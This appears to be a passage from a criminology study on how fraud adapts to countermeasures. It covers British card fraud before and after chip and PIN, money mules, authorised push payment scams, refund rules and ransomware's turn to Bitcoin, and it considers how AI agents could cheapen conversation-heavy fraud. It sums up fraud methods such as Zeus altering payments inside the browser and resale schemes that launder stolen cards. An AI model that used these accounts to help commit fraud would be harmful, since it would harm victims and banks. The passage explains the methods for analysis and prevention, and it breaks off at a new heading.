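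Suppose a fraud requires six hours of friendly messages to each victim, one victim in ten pays, and the average payment is £300. Each attempt brings in £30 on average. For an offender who could earn £10 an hour elsewhere, the six hours are worth £60, so the fraud is not worth committing even with no risk. If an agent writes the messages and the offender spends half an hour supervising, the time costs £5, and the fraud is profitable unless the agent and the risk together cost more than £25. An agent saves almost nothing on bulk spam, which already takes only a few seconds of work per victim. Agents also do little for crimes in which the main deterrent is risk, such as withdrawing stolen money from an account in one's own name. The largest growth should therefore come in frauds that need a lot of conversation or research and carry little risk, provided that no other step limits them.

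Agents should also make it easier to switch between crimes. Offenders tend to stick to what they know because a new crime requires new skills. An agent that can write malware as readily as a romance scammer's messages makes those crimes more alike for the offender, so a fraudster whose usual method stops working has more crimes to switch to. On this reasoning, the displacement rates in Guerette and Bowers's review are too low for offenders with capable agents.

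Diffusion of benefits may shrink for a related reason. Burglars avoid the street next to a patrolled one partly because finding out whether it is safe is difficult and risky. An attacker whose software tests every company's systems does not need to guess which ones are well defended. A firm that has relied on its neighbours' good security to discourage attackers would lose that protection.

The number of newcomers is harder to predict. Some booter customers gave up when they had to pay in Bitcoin, which suggests that small obstacles keep many casual offenders out, and removing obstacles should let some of them in. But people with no skill had long been able to rent attacks for a few dollars a month. The difficulty of finding and paying a seller, and perhaps the fear of a police visit, put customers off. An agent would have to be easier to obtain than the existing services, or feel safer,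 to attract many people who have so far stayed out.

### Where the theory is weak

Routine activity theory takes the inclination to offend as given, so it cannot predict how many people would commit fraud if fraud became easy. The predictions above concern which crimes become more attractive, not how much crime there will be.

This account risks explaining any outcome after the event. If thieves move from one crime to another, a criminologist can say that the two had similar properties, and if they do not, that the properties differed. The account makes a prediction only if someone lists the relevant properties first. Displacement is also hard to measure. According to Hesseling's review, several forms can happen at once, so researchers may never be able to confirm how much has occurred.

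Making crime easier may not simply reverse the effects of making it harder. A person who stops buying attacks because of a police warning has learned about the risk and will not necessarily forget it when the price falls. Habits and reputations also keep people in a trade after the conditions that drew them in have gone.

Finally, booters are an unusual crime to generalise from. Many of their customers are teenagers trying to win online games, and the police see a large share of them as minors who need a warning more than a prosecution. Gangs that steal for a living have more reason to persist. Payment card fraud is closer to that case, and banks have recorded how their losses from each type of fraud changed after they introduced chip cards.

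## Card fraud before and after chip cards

Britain moved its payment cards from signatures to chip and PIN between 2004 and 2006. The payments industry had recorded its losses by type of fraud since 1991, so the effect of the new cards is unusually easy to follow.

### How criminals copied cards

Before chip cards, payment cards stored their account details on a magnetic stripe. The stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so anyone who reads it once can write the data onto a blank card that a shop's terminal can't tell from the original. Thieves collected the data by skimming, and some still do. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, they attach a disguised reader to the card slot of a cash machine or ticket machine, and at cash machines they also film the customer's PIN with a miniature camera.

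A chip is a tiny computer with a secret key. For each payment it calculates a new code, which the bank checks, so a thief who records one payment learns a code that won't work again. The chip was meant to reduce counterfeiting, and the PIN protected genuine cards that were lost, stolen or intercepted in the post. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, uses this distinction to interpret the loss figures.

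Chip cards left several routes open to thieves. Banks kept the stripe on the cards so that customers could pay in countries without chip terminals, and a copied stripe still worked there too. The chip plays no part in online and telephone purchases, where the buyer gives only the card's number and a few other details. The industry calls fraud on these purchases card-not-present or remote purchase fraud. A thief who obtained both the card and the PIN could also still use them as before.

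The rollout created a further opportunity for fraud because banks had to post millions of new cards. Losses on cards stolen in the post rose by 62% in 2004, to £72.9 million. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2005) reported that the industry body APACS blamed the rise on fraudsters stealing as much as they could before the new system started.

### British losses from 2004 to 2025

The table gives losses on UK-issued cards in millions of pounds, with each type's share of the total in brackets. The breakdown by type for 2004 to 2008 comes from APACS figures published by Electronic Payments International. The figures for use abroad come from East & Partners' *Report shows fall in credit card fraud committed overseas* (2005) and PYMNTS (2011). Figures for later years come from UK Finance's *Fraud the Facts 2019* (2019) and the 2026 report. The first two losses per £100 are from Professional Security.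 The shares are calculated from these sources, and the amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

| | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2011 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-not-present | 150.8 (30%) | 212.7 (50%) | 328.4 (54%) | 221.0 (65%) | 506.4 (75%) | 423.5 (71%) |
| Counterfeit | 129.7 (26%) | 98.6 (23%) | 169.8 (28%) | 36.1 (11%) | 16.3 (2%) | 4.7 (1%) |
| Lost or stolen | 114.4 (23%) | 68.5 (16%) | 54.1 (9%) | 50.1 (15%) | 95.1 (14%) | 109.8 (18%) |
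| Stolen in the post | 72.9 (14%) | 15.4 (4%) | 10.2 (2%) | 11.3 (3%) | 6.3 (1%) | 2.8 (under 1%) |
| Card identity theft | 36.9 (7%) | 31.9 (7%) | 47.4 (8%) | 22.5 (7%) | 47.3 (7%) | 54.0 (9%) |
| **Total** | 504.8 | 427.0 | 609.9 | 341.0 | 671.4 | 594.9 |
| Used abroad (all types) | 92.5 (18%) | 117.1 (27%) | 230.1 (38%) | 80.0 (23%) | 174.8 (26%) | 149.8 (25%) |
| Loss per £100 spent | 14.1p | 9.5p | 12.4p | 5.9p | 8.4p | 5.7p |

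Chip cards quickly reduced fraud in British shops. Losses on face-to-face purchases fell from £218.8 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, according to *Card fraud up by a quarter* (2008). Fraud on cards stolen in the post almost disappeared.

Counterfeit fraud on British cards dipped and then returned abroad. Fraud abroad on these cards fell from £138.4 million in 2001 to £92.5 million in 2004, before the rollout, even though people were using their cards overseas more. In 2007 it rose by 77%, and Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%* reports that most of that year's counterfeit fraud came from details stolen in Britain and used on copied cards elsewhere. The United States headed the list of countries, according to FashionCapital's *Fraud the Facts 2008* (2008). This is the clearest case of displacement in the card figures, because a falling trend reversed soon after the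 rollout and criminals were still using stolen stripe data.

Counterfeit losses then fell by 79% between 2008 and 2011. The industry credited the spread of chip terminals to other countries, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the United States did not begin switching to chips until 2015. PYMNTS also lists better fraud detection, more data sharing between banks and upgraded chips on British cards as causes.

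Overseas card fraud had changed by 2018. UK Finance attributes 85% of that year's overseas losses to remote purchases from foreign retailers, which a thief can make without a copied card or anyone in the retailer's country.

Fraud on lost and stolen cards fell until 2010 and then more than doubled. UK Finance describes low-tech methods, such as watching someone type their PIN at a cash machine and then distracting them, or posing as police and collecting the card from the victim's doorstep. In cash terms, losses in 2025 were nearly as high as in 2004, but they had fallen from about 3p to about 1p per £100 spent.

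### Did the chip push fraud online?

Card-not-present losses more than doubled between 2004 and 2008. Pinsent Masons (2005) reported a 29% rise in the first half of 2005, which APACS was already blaming on the success of chip and PIN. Over the full year, however, these losses rose by 21%, less than the 24% rise in 2004, when the rollout was still under way.

The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009) reports that card-not-present losses rose by 243% between 2001 and 2008, while the value of online shopping rose by 524%, from £6.6 billion to £41.2 billion. These losses therefore fell relative to online spending. The comparison overstates the fall, however, because the losses also cover telephone and mail-order sales, which probably grew more slowly than online shopping.

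One way to estimate displacement is to ask what losses would have been in 2008 if the earlier trend had continued. From 2001 to 2004 they grew by about 16% a year, which gives

£150.8m × 1.16⁴ ≈ £273m

against an actual figure of £328 million. On this estimate displacement accounts for about £55 million, or under a third of the rise since 2004. Using growth only up to 2003, before the rollout year, lowers the expected figure to about £225 million and nearly doubles the estimate, to roughly £100 million. If losses had instead kept pace with online shopping, they would have reached almost £600 million, leaving nothing for displacement to explain.

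The 2006 totals put a firmer limit on how much fraud could have been displaced. Since 2004, losses from the three types of fraud that chip and PIN was meant to stop had fallen by £134.5 million, while card-not-present losses had risen by £61.9 million. So even if displaced criminals had caused the entire rise, they would have replaced less than half of what they had lost. By 2008 this limit no longer held, because counterfeiting had recovered abroad and card-not-present losses had kept rising.

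Displacement was probably the smaller part of the rise in remote fraud, but no calculation of this kind can settle the matter, because banks record transactions, not offenders. A gang that gave up skimming to buy televisions with stolen card numbers looks the same in the figures as a newcomer. It also makes little sense to divide the rise neatly between the chip and online shopping, because their effects multiply. Without online shops, displaced criminals would have had far fewer places to use stolen numbers, and without the chip, fewer of them would have had a reason to look.

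### Losses per £100 spent

The loss per £100 spent corrects for the growth in card use. It was falling long before chip cards. Levi and Handley (2002) put it at 14.5p in 2000, less than half its 1991 level. It fell to 5.9p in 2011, rose to 8.4p in 2018 and was 5.7p in 2025. Small differences between years mean little because the industry's measure of spending seems to vary. CTMfile's *Fraud losses on UK cards rose 16% in 2013* gives 7.4p for that year, but the losses and total spending in the same article work out at 8.5p.

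Remote purchases are much riskier than the average suggests. In 2018 Britons lost 13p to fraud for every £100 they spent remotely, compared with about 4p per £100 of other card spending. They lost 25p per £100 on overseas websites and 10.5p on British ones, as one would expect if fraudsters seek out shops with weaker checks.

The gap has since narrowed, even as more shopping has moved online. Online purchases rose from 43.7% of consumer card spending in September 2019 to 50.5% in September 2025, according to Britain's statistics office, the ONS. Card-not-present losses fell over the same years, from £470.2 million to £423.5 million. UK Finance puts total card spending at just over £1 trillion, which suggests a loss of roughly 8p per £100 of remote spending. For many online payments, banks now ask for a second proof of identity, such as a one-time passcode sent by text message.

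Fraudsters have adapted to this check as well, by persuading customers to read out their passcodes. UK Finance reports that the fraudsters use a passcode to make a single purchase or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet on their own phone. Card-not-present cases rose by half between 2023 and 2025, to a record 3.2 million, but the average loss fell to £132, from £300 in 2016.

All these figures leave out money that banks refuse to refund. Light Blue Touchpaper notes that when banks introduced passwords for online shopping, some also changed their terms to make customers liable for purchases made with the password. Part of the fall in remote losses after 2008 may therefore have come from shifting losses to customers. The omission is probably less serious now, since UK Finance said in 2019 that banks refunded customers in over 98% of cases.

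### The United States after October 2015

American card networks gave shops a financial reason to install chip terminals. From October 2015, a shop without one became liable for counterfeit fraud committed there with a chip card (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*). EMV is the technical standard for chip cards. Before then, the bank that issued the card generally paid for such fraud.

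Many people expected online fraud to surge after the switch to chip cards. Digital Transactions reports that it did, but Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no surge in the rate of fraud on debit cards. On the large networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, the rate rose from 14.3 cents per $100 spent remotely in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before the switch could have had much effect. It then rose by about 2 cents from 2015 to 2017 and again from 2017 to 2019. Both accounts can be true because remote debit spending on those networks grew fivefold between 2011 and 2021, so the amount stolen could rise sharply even though the rate rose slowly.

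Hayashi suggests two reasons for the difference from other countries. American criminals had less need to move online, because they could still use copied stripes and many payments required no PIN. American banks and shops also had better tools against online fraud by 2015 than British ones had in 2004. The first explanation supports displacement, since fraud moved less where criminals could still use the old method. The second suggests that strong online defences can prevent the move. The American data can't separate the two explanations either.

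The newest American figures are for 2023. Hayashi (2026), in a later briefing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, finds that in-person fraud on the large networks cost 14.2 cents per $100, compared with 1.0 cent in Australia and 0.7 in the European Economic Area. Counterfeit cards alone accounted for 8.0 cents, eight years after the liability rule. The remote fraud rate has continued to rise. These calculations cover only debit cards from larger banks, which make up more than two-thirds of debit spending by value.

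Who pays for fraud seems to affect how hard anyone tries to stop it. American shops bear most losses from remote fraud, and their loss rate on the large networks rose from 10 cents per $100 in 2011 to 15 cents in 2019, while the banks' rate stayed around 4 cents. Light Blue Touchpaper suggested a similar pattern in Britain. Banks spent £1–2 billion on chip and PIN, which cut losses they mostly paid for themselves, but comparatively little on preventing remote fraud, whose cost fell on many separate retailers.

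### What happened to the trade in stolen cards

Copying a card's magnetic stripe is physical work. Criminals have to fit a reader and make the counterfeit cards, and after the chip rollout they also had to carry them to a cash machine in another country. Remote fraud needs only card details, which criminals can steal in bulk. UK Finance reports that breaches at three well-known companies in 2018 exposed around 6.3 million cards to attempted theft.

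Different buyers want stripe data and card numbers with security codes. The three-digit code printed on a card is not on its stripe, so stripe data is of little use at an online shop that asks for the code. A card number with its code is no use for making a convincing copy of the card. When chips made copied cards harder to spend, demand shifted from stripe data to numbers with codes. The market for stolen card data already existed, since the CarderPlanet forum had opened in 2001.

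Criminals also changed how they turned stolen card data into money. In one scheme that UK Finance describes, a fraudster advertises discounted goods on social media. When a customer pays, the fraudster buys the item from a genuine shop with somebody else's card details and keeps the customer's money. The customer may receive what they ordered and never learn that they helped the fraudster turn stolen card details into cash. The scheme requires a believable shop and a steady supply of card details, but no card reader or travel abroad.

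### How far the lesson applies to AI agents

By the four questions used earlier to judge a transformation, the offence did not change, since using someone else's card details to obtain money or goods was already fraud before the chip. The organisation changed in part, as data thieves and online sellers replaced people who copied cards by hand. Shops bore more of the loss, and remote purchases needed a separate defence because the chip did not protect them. Card fraud moved to remote purchases, and for a few years to other countries, but was still recognisably the same kind of crime.

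This took years to become clear. In 2006, total losses were 15% below their 2004 level, and APACS could reasonably claim a success. By 2008 they were 21% above it, and someone looking only at the total might have called the new cards a failure. Counterfeit fraud took another decade to become negligible, and remote losses did not peak until 2018. One or two years of loss figures could be just as misleading about the effect of AI agents.

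APACS judged chip and PIN against a weak benchmark. It had forecast that losses would pass £800 million in 2005 without the system, and it treated the gap between that forecast and actual losses as evidence of success. Losses would have had to rise 58% in a single year to reach £800 million, although the first chip cards may already have lowered the 2004 figure.

The effect of AI agents on crime is harder to predict and measure than that of chip cards. Chips blocked one route for fraud, and only banks could use them. Agents can make many kinds of crime cheaper at once, though banks can also use them, for instance to spot unusual payments. Countries adopted chip cards on different, known dates, so researchers could compare Britain with places that still relied on the magnetic stripe. That comparison is harder with agents because they have no rollout date and criminals everywhere can use much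 the same models.

AI agents could also help criminals adapt faster. Criminals took about two years to move large-scale counterfeiting abroad, perhaps because they needed people there to use the cards. A fraud that needs only software and conversation doesn't have this delay. But agents don't help much with finding people to use cards at cash machines, so not every part of card fraud would speed up.

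AI agents would most likely affect card fraud figures through the theft of passcodes, because stealing each one requires a convincing conversation with the victim. In a foreword to the 2026 report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection systems, predict that agents will help criminals expand their operations. The jump in small remote thefts since 2023 is consistent with that prediction, but also with a growing number of human fraudsters working from social media. UK Finance sorts cases by how the thief used the card and has no category for whether a person or a machine persuaded the customer to reveal the code.

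## Online banking fraud and the move to ransomware

Theft from online bank accounts changed much more than card fraud did. It started around 2003 with stolen passwords, and thieves soon had far more passwords than they could use because they had few safe ways to get the money out. Some fraudsters responded by persuading account holders to send the money themselves. Others stopped stealing from bank accounts and held computers to ransom for cryptocurrency.

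### Phishing and banking malware

In the early phishing frauds, a password was usually enough to make a transfer. According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, a phishing site typically fooled 20 people a day until someone took it down, and separate groups often ran the websites, sent the spam and hired the money mules. Moore found that the firms that remove phishing sites cooperated less than the criminals did, and that the sites would have stayed up for about half as long if the firms had worked together.

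Banks responded with one-time codes, which customers read from a printed list, a small device or a text message. A thief who had only the password could no longer send money. But the code shows only that the customer is present, not which payment they meant to approve. Malware on the customer's own computer could therefore use the code to approve a different payment.

Zeus, which appeared in about 2007, became the best-known malware of this type. A typical theft went like this:

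1. The customer's computer picks up the malware from an email attachment or a compromised website.
2. The malware does nothing visible until the customer logs in to the bank's real website.
3. It then alters the session from inside the browser. It may add a box asking for extra security details, or change the payee and the amount while the screen still shows the payment the customer intended.
4. The bank receives an instruction from the customer's usual computer, with a valid code, and sends the money to a mule.

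Van Wegberg explains in *Outsourcing Cybercrime* (2020) that a gang could make or buy each component of an online banking fraud scheme: the malware, its distribution, the automated account takeover and the cash-out.

Banks then tied the code to the payment. The customer types the payee's account number and the amount into a separate device, which calculates a code that works only for that payment. If malware swaps the payee, the code no longer matches. Some gangs got around this by telling customers to enter the thief's account number for a "security test", which is closer to a confidence trick than to hacking. Banks also compared each payment with the customer's habits and held back unusual ones.

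These defences appear to work in Britain, though slowly. Losses from internet banking fraud, in which the thief makes the payment, rose from £101.8 million in 2016 to £159.7 million in 2020, then fell to £52.6 million in 2025, the lowest since 2011. UK Finance attributes part of the fall to customers leaving the web for phone apps. But losses through the apps also fell in 2025, for the first time, even though cases rose by 21%. Across online, phone and app banking, banks stopped 70p of every £1 that thieves tried to take.

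### Plenty of passwords, few mules

In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued that thieves were held back by the difficulty of moving stolen money, and never by a lack of passwords. Under a US rule, Regulation E, a consumer whose bank password is stolen can lose at most $50 if they report it promptly. If anyone with a password could send money irreversibly and without trace, dishonest customers could move their own savings to a hidden account, report a theft and collect a refund. Because banks offer these refunds and stay in business, the researchers reasoned that such transfers must be hard to make.

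A thief therefore needs someone else to make the irreversible payment. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule who thinks the job is genuine. The mule keeps $900 and wires $8,100 abroad, in person and with a signature. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the $9,000 and takes it back from the mule, so the thief has in effect stolen $8,100 from the mule. If the mule can't repay, a bank is left with the debt.

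Their evidence that mules were scarce came from several directions:

- Researchers who examined a single botnet, Torpig, found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled one transfer of just under $10,000. Using every Torpig password would have taken some 300,000 mules a year.
- Sellers on underground markets offered logins for accounts holding $10 million in total for $500. Nobody who could empty the accounts would sell so cheaply.
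- In five thefts that Krebs had documented, thieves took about $5 million and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of it.

*Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016, first presented in 2010) compares phishing targets. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal, while less than 1% imitated America's four largest investment firms combined. Fidelity, one of the four, held about a hundred times as much money as PayPal handled in a year, and protected it with only a username and password. But money was much easier to get out of PayPal, because it existed to let strangers pay each other.

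If they are right, making passwords somewhat harder to steal would not reduce theft at all. Thieves would simply have fewer spare passwords.

According to the blogger jabenninghoff's *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (2012), Krebs objected that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which had to bear their own losses. Florêncio and Herley had limited their claims to American consumers and accepted that businesses made better targets. They estimated that if thieves took $10,000 a year from 1% of America's 1.25 million businesses with 10 to 1,000 employees, the total would be $125 million. Krebs's objection concerns who lost the money, but thefts from businesses needed mules too.

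The price evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Florêncio and Herley acknowledge, researchers had seen only offers, never a completed sale. In earlier work, Florêncio and Herley had also attributed low prices to sellers who cheat their customers. The PayPal comparison and the reversed transfers do not have these problems.

Some mules knowingly took part. SecurityWeek describes accomplices who flew to the United States on temporary visas, opened accounts with fake passports and collected the stolen money. Gangs that paid for flights must have found local mules hard to recruit, which supports the idea of a shortage but also shows that money and effort could ease it. In October 2010 the FBI said that one Zeus gang had tried to steal $220 million and had succeeded in stealing $70 million.

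Criminals can still find money mules. Intelligence shared by British banks helped to disrupt 12,438 of them in 2025, and the industry teaches school pupils not to lend out their accounts.

### Persuading customers to send the money

Authorised push payment (APP) fraud avoids most of the banks' defences because the account holder makes the payment. The fraudster might pose as the bank's security team, a builder with new account details or a seller of concert tickets. One-time codes and payment devices don't stop the fraud, because the customer uses them willingly. In Florêncio and Herley's terms, the victim now does what the mule used to do, authorising a payment that is then hard to disown.

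The fraudster still needs an account to receive the money. But British bank transfers arrive almost at once, and a mule can pass the money to a second mule before the victim suspects anything.

UK Finance has comparable figures for APP fraud only from 2020. The table gives losses in millions of pounds. One row covers payments that fraudsters diverted from a genuine payee, such as a solicitor, and another covers payments to a dishonest payee, such as a fake investment fund. Each of these two rows is the sum of UK Finance's figures for four types of scam.

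| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet banking fraud (thief pays) | 159.7 | 158.3 | 114.1 | 88.7 | 77.8 | 52.6 |
| APP fraud (customer pays) | 420.7 | 583.2 | 485.2 | 459.7 | 484.0 | 576.4 |
| – diverted payments | 220.3 | 284.2 | 240.5 | 198.1 | 160.1 | 139.3 |
| – dishonest payees | 200.5 | 298.8 | 244.6 | 261.5 | 323.9 | 437.2 |

APP losses were £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Recent figures may be corrected later. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* gives the 2024 total as "more than £450m", and UK Finance has since put it at £484.0 million.

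Losses to dishonest payees have more than doubled since 2020. Victims lost £221.5 million to investment scams alone in 2025 and a further £126.3 million in the first half of 2026. These frauds can require a lot of conversation. Romance scam victims make almost ten payments on average, usually small ones at first, as the fraudster builds trust.

### What payee checks and refunds achieved

Britain's largest banks introduced Confirmation of Payee in 2020. When a customer sets up a payment, the bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account and warns of a mismatch. This should catch an invoice scam in which the customer thinks the account belongs to a builder but it belongs to a money mule. It can't catch a fake investment firm whose account is in the firm's own name.

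The table broadly fits this reasoning. Diverted payments fell by half between 2021 and 2025, while payments to dishonest payees rose by almost half. However, diverted payments rose by 29% in 2021, after the largest banks had introduced the check. Banks also added payment warnings and ran publicity campaigns over the same years, so nobody can say how much of the later fall came from checking names.

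Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most consumers who fall for an authorised push payment (APP) scam. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* explains the terms: the sending and receiving firms share the cost of refunds up to £85,000, and the scheme excludes card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency. The limit was cut from a planned £415,000 after objections from parts of the banking industry. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the rule's first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the money lost to scams it covers.

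The rule makes the receiving bank pay half, which gives a bank that holds a mule's account much more reason to look for mules than it had before.

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to find out whether fraud fell. The consultants asked 19 firms for data on scams by payment date and counted only those that victims reported within six months, so that recent periods were comparable with earlier ones. After adjustment for a summer peak, losses to scams over Faster Payments, the main British system for bank transfers, were 21% lower in the year after the rule than in 2023, a fall of about £73 million a year.

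Every firm came under the rule at once, so Frontier Economics had no control group. Its best evidence is how the results differed between firms. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some did not cut it at all. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, which probably explains some of the difference, but a fall of 94% is hard to attribute to chance.

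UK Finance's figures seem to contradict this, since they show APP losses rising by 19% in 2025. Much of the conflict arises because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the 2025 cases began before the rule. This delay is a weaker explanation for the first half of 2026, when losses were still rising even though a growing share of cases must have begun under the rule.

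Fraudsters may also have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that consumer losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If displacement caused the whole rise, it would offset about half of the £73 million. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were growing before the rule, and the main estimate already includes many of them. Frontier Economics left Confirmation of Payee out of the evaluation.

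The evidence suggests that the refund rule reduced ordinary domestic scams, which victims report quickly, but had much less effect on investment fraud. UK Finance complains that refunds are "not stopping fraud", which is fair about fraud overall but too strong for the scams the rule covers. The regulator plans to consult on changes in December 2026, according to the PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap*.

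### Ransomware before and after Bitcoin

Ransomware gangs don't need to access a victim's bank account, because the victim pays them directly. The idea is older than online banking. In December 1989 Joseph Popp, an American biologist, mailed about 20,000 floppy disks to magazine subscribers and to people who had attended a conference on AIDS. The disks held a real questionnaire about the risk of infection and a program that hid folders and scrambled file names after the computer had restarted about 90 times. The program then displayed a demand for $189.

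CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, did essentially the same thing.

| | AIDS trojan, 1989 | CryptoLocker, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Disks sent by post | Email attachments and an existing botnet |
| Lock | One key, which anyone could recover from the program | A separate key for each victim, held on the gang's server |
| Payment | Banker's draft or money order, posted to a box in Panama | About $300 in Bitcoin or prepaid vouchers |
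| Result | Free repair tools; police arrested Popp | Estimates of takings from $3 million to $27 million |

Popp's scheme had weaknesses in both its encryption and its payment method. Programmers could undo the damage because the program contained the decryption key. A victim who wanted to pay had to buy an international draft, mail it and wait, and the police could ask who rented the post office box.

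The encryption method behind ransomware was known long before criminals had a good way to collect ransoms. In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung described how an extortionist could use public-key encryption, in which one key locks a file and only a different key unlocks it. The malware carries only the locking key, so analyzing it doesn't help the victim recover the files. Criminals were using this method by the mid-2000s, but ransomware remained a minor nuisance. They collected small sums through online payment companies, which could close their accounts, or through prepaid vouchers, which they then had to sell at a discount.

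Bitcoin, which started in 2009, let victims pay without a payment company. A victim anywhere can send any amount to an address that carries no name, and no bank can reverse the payment. Florêncio and Herley thought thieves could not get an irreversible transfer like this without a money mule. Because the victim makes the payment knowingly, a bank's fraud check has nothing to detect.

Ransomware has a direct link to bank theft. CryptoLocker spread through Gameover Zeus, a botnet built on a later version of the Zeus malware, and American prosecutors named the same man, Evgeniy Bogachev, as a leader of the gang behind both. Other groups followed, using Dridex and TrickBot, which both began as banking malware, to put ransomware on company networks. These gangs already knew how to get into computers, and they kept using the same tools after they changed how they made money.

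For several years, ransomware added to account theft rather than replacing it. The FBI estimated that Gameover Zeus took more than $100 million from bank accounts, far more than CryptoLocker ever earned. British losses to internet banking fraud were higher in 2020 than in 2016.

### Affiliates and stolen data

Ransomware gangs at first charged households a few hundred dollars, then collected larger sums by attacking organisations. In February 2016 a Los Angeles hospital, Hollywood Presbyterian, paid 40 bitcoins, then worth about $17,000, to get its systems back. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, paid 75 bitcoins, about $4.4 million, which would have been impractical to collect in $300 vouchers.

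Breaking into a large network takes time and people, and most big gangs organised the work through affiliates. A core group writes the ransomware, runs the website where victims pay and often handles the negotiation. Affiliates find the victims, break in and launch the ransomware, and the two sides split the ransom. DarkSide, the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack, kept 25% of ransoms under $500,000 and only 10% of those over $5 million, which encouraged affiliates to choose large companies. Some affiliates buy access to networks from criminals who specialise in obtaining it.

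This arrangement resembles the booter trade, where newcomers resold a larger operator's capacity, but it involves much more money between people who don't trust each other. Lusthaus regards cooperation between such people as the central puzzle of organised cybercrime, since anonymous criminals can neither sue nor easily threaten a partner. Cryptocurrency helped because the payment site could send each side its share when the victim paid. In 2020 the group REvil also deposited about $1 million in Bitcoin on a Russian-language forum to show recruits that it could pay them. The system sometimes fails. In 2024 an affiliate of the BlackCat group complained that its operators had kept all of a $22 million ransom from Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company.

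Organisations with good backups could restore their own files and refuse to pay. From late 2019, gangs responded by copying the data before encrypting it, so that they could also threaten to publish it. The group Maze published files from Allied Universal, a security company that had refused its demand, and within a year many gangs had their own websites for stolen data. Backups do not prevent publication, and paying offers little protection because a victim cannot check that the gang has deleted its copies. After the Change Healthcare payment, a second group claimed to hold the data and demanded money again. Some gangs now skip the encryption and only threaten to publish.

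### Why payment mattered more than hacking

By the four questions set out earlier, ransomware changed more than either card fraud or APP fraud did. Extortion is an old offence, but the organisation is different. The core groups recruit affiliates and negotiators, and they don't need a mule for every theft. The victims are different too, because ransomware lets criminals make money from data that is valuable mainly to its owner, such as a hospital's patient records. Existing defences also failed, because the checks that banks had spent a decade improving look for payments the customer did not intend or understand, and ransomware victims know what they are paying for.

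Authorised push payment (APP) fraud changed less. The customer makes the payment instead of the thief, but the offence is still fraud, the gang still needs money mules, and a rule that made receiving banks pay seems to have reduced this type of fraud.

The order of events is the best reason to think that payment was the decisive change. Strong encryption was available to extortionists for well over a decade before ransomware became a large business. Botnets, which bank thieves had built, were also available. CryptoLocker combined existing techniques with a better way of collecting money. More impressive hacking came later, as in 2021, when REvil hijacked the updates of Kaseya, a software supplier, so that its customers received ransomware instead of a security fix. By then gangs had been collecting ransoms for years, and the income had given them a reason to invest in such methods.

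The early use of vouchers suggests that small-scale ransomware needed only a payment that was quick and hard to reverse, and that cryptocurrency mattered most for the later ransoms of thousands or millions of dollars. In about 2012, gangs were already making money from fake police notices that locked a computer's screen until the owner paid a "fine" by voucher. CryptoLocker took vouchers as well as Bitcoin. Bitcoin was more than four years old when CryptoLocker appeared, but that delay is weaker evidence against cryptocurrency's importance, because victims could not pay in Bitcoin until there were exchanges where an ordinary person could buy some.

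The multimillion-dollar ransoms depended not only on cryptocurrency but also on affiliates who could take over whole networks, and on governments, above all Russia's, that rarely arrested them. Bitcoin payments can be traced because the records are public, and within weeks the FBI recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins that Colonial Pipeline paid. Gangs still have to change their coins into ordinary money, which exchanges and police can obstruct. But the gangs can do this later and in bulk, without having to hurry before a bank reverses the payment.

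So payment was necessary for the change, and hacking skill then determined how large it became. Florêncio and Herley came close to anticipating this in 2011. They argued that hackers' turn from vandalism to stealing money was good news, because banks were well defended and the same people would do more harm elsewhere. They assumed that wrecking computers made no money, but two years later CryptoLocker's victims were paying ransoms in Bitcoin.

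This history suggests first asking how the criminals who use AI agents get paid. Extra passwords would have been little use to bank thieves in 2010, because they were short of mules. A shortage of mules would not limit an agent working for a ransomware affiliate, so each additional break-in could bring another ransom until something else ran short.

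## Finding the step that limits a crime

A shortage of money mules limited bank theft, and the lack of a good way to collect ransoms limited ransomware. Other crimes have different limits. In April 2020 a 17-year-old schoolboy in Lincolnshire copied the website of Love2shop, a British seller of gift vouchers, and bought Google advertisements that put his copy above the real site. He took it down after a week, having made £6,000. When police arrested him that August, he had the details of 12,000 payment cards on his computer and owned 197 PayPal accounts that had received £323,000 in total.

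Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, call the fraud "pretty run-of-the-mill", although the judge called it sophisticated. Copying a website is easy, and anyone can buy an advertisement. Spreading the money over many PayPal accounts is also a standard trick, because a busy account attracts notice. The fraudster's accounts took in about £1,640 each, and he had about 60 card numbers for every account. He was probably not short of card numbers, so an AI agent that stole more would have done little for him.

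### Cybercrime as a start-up

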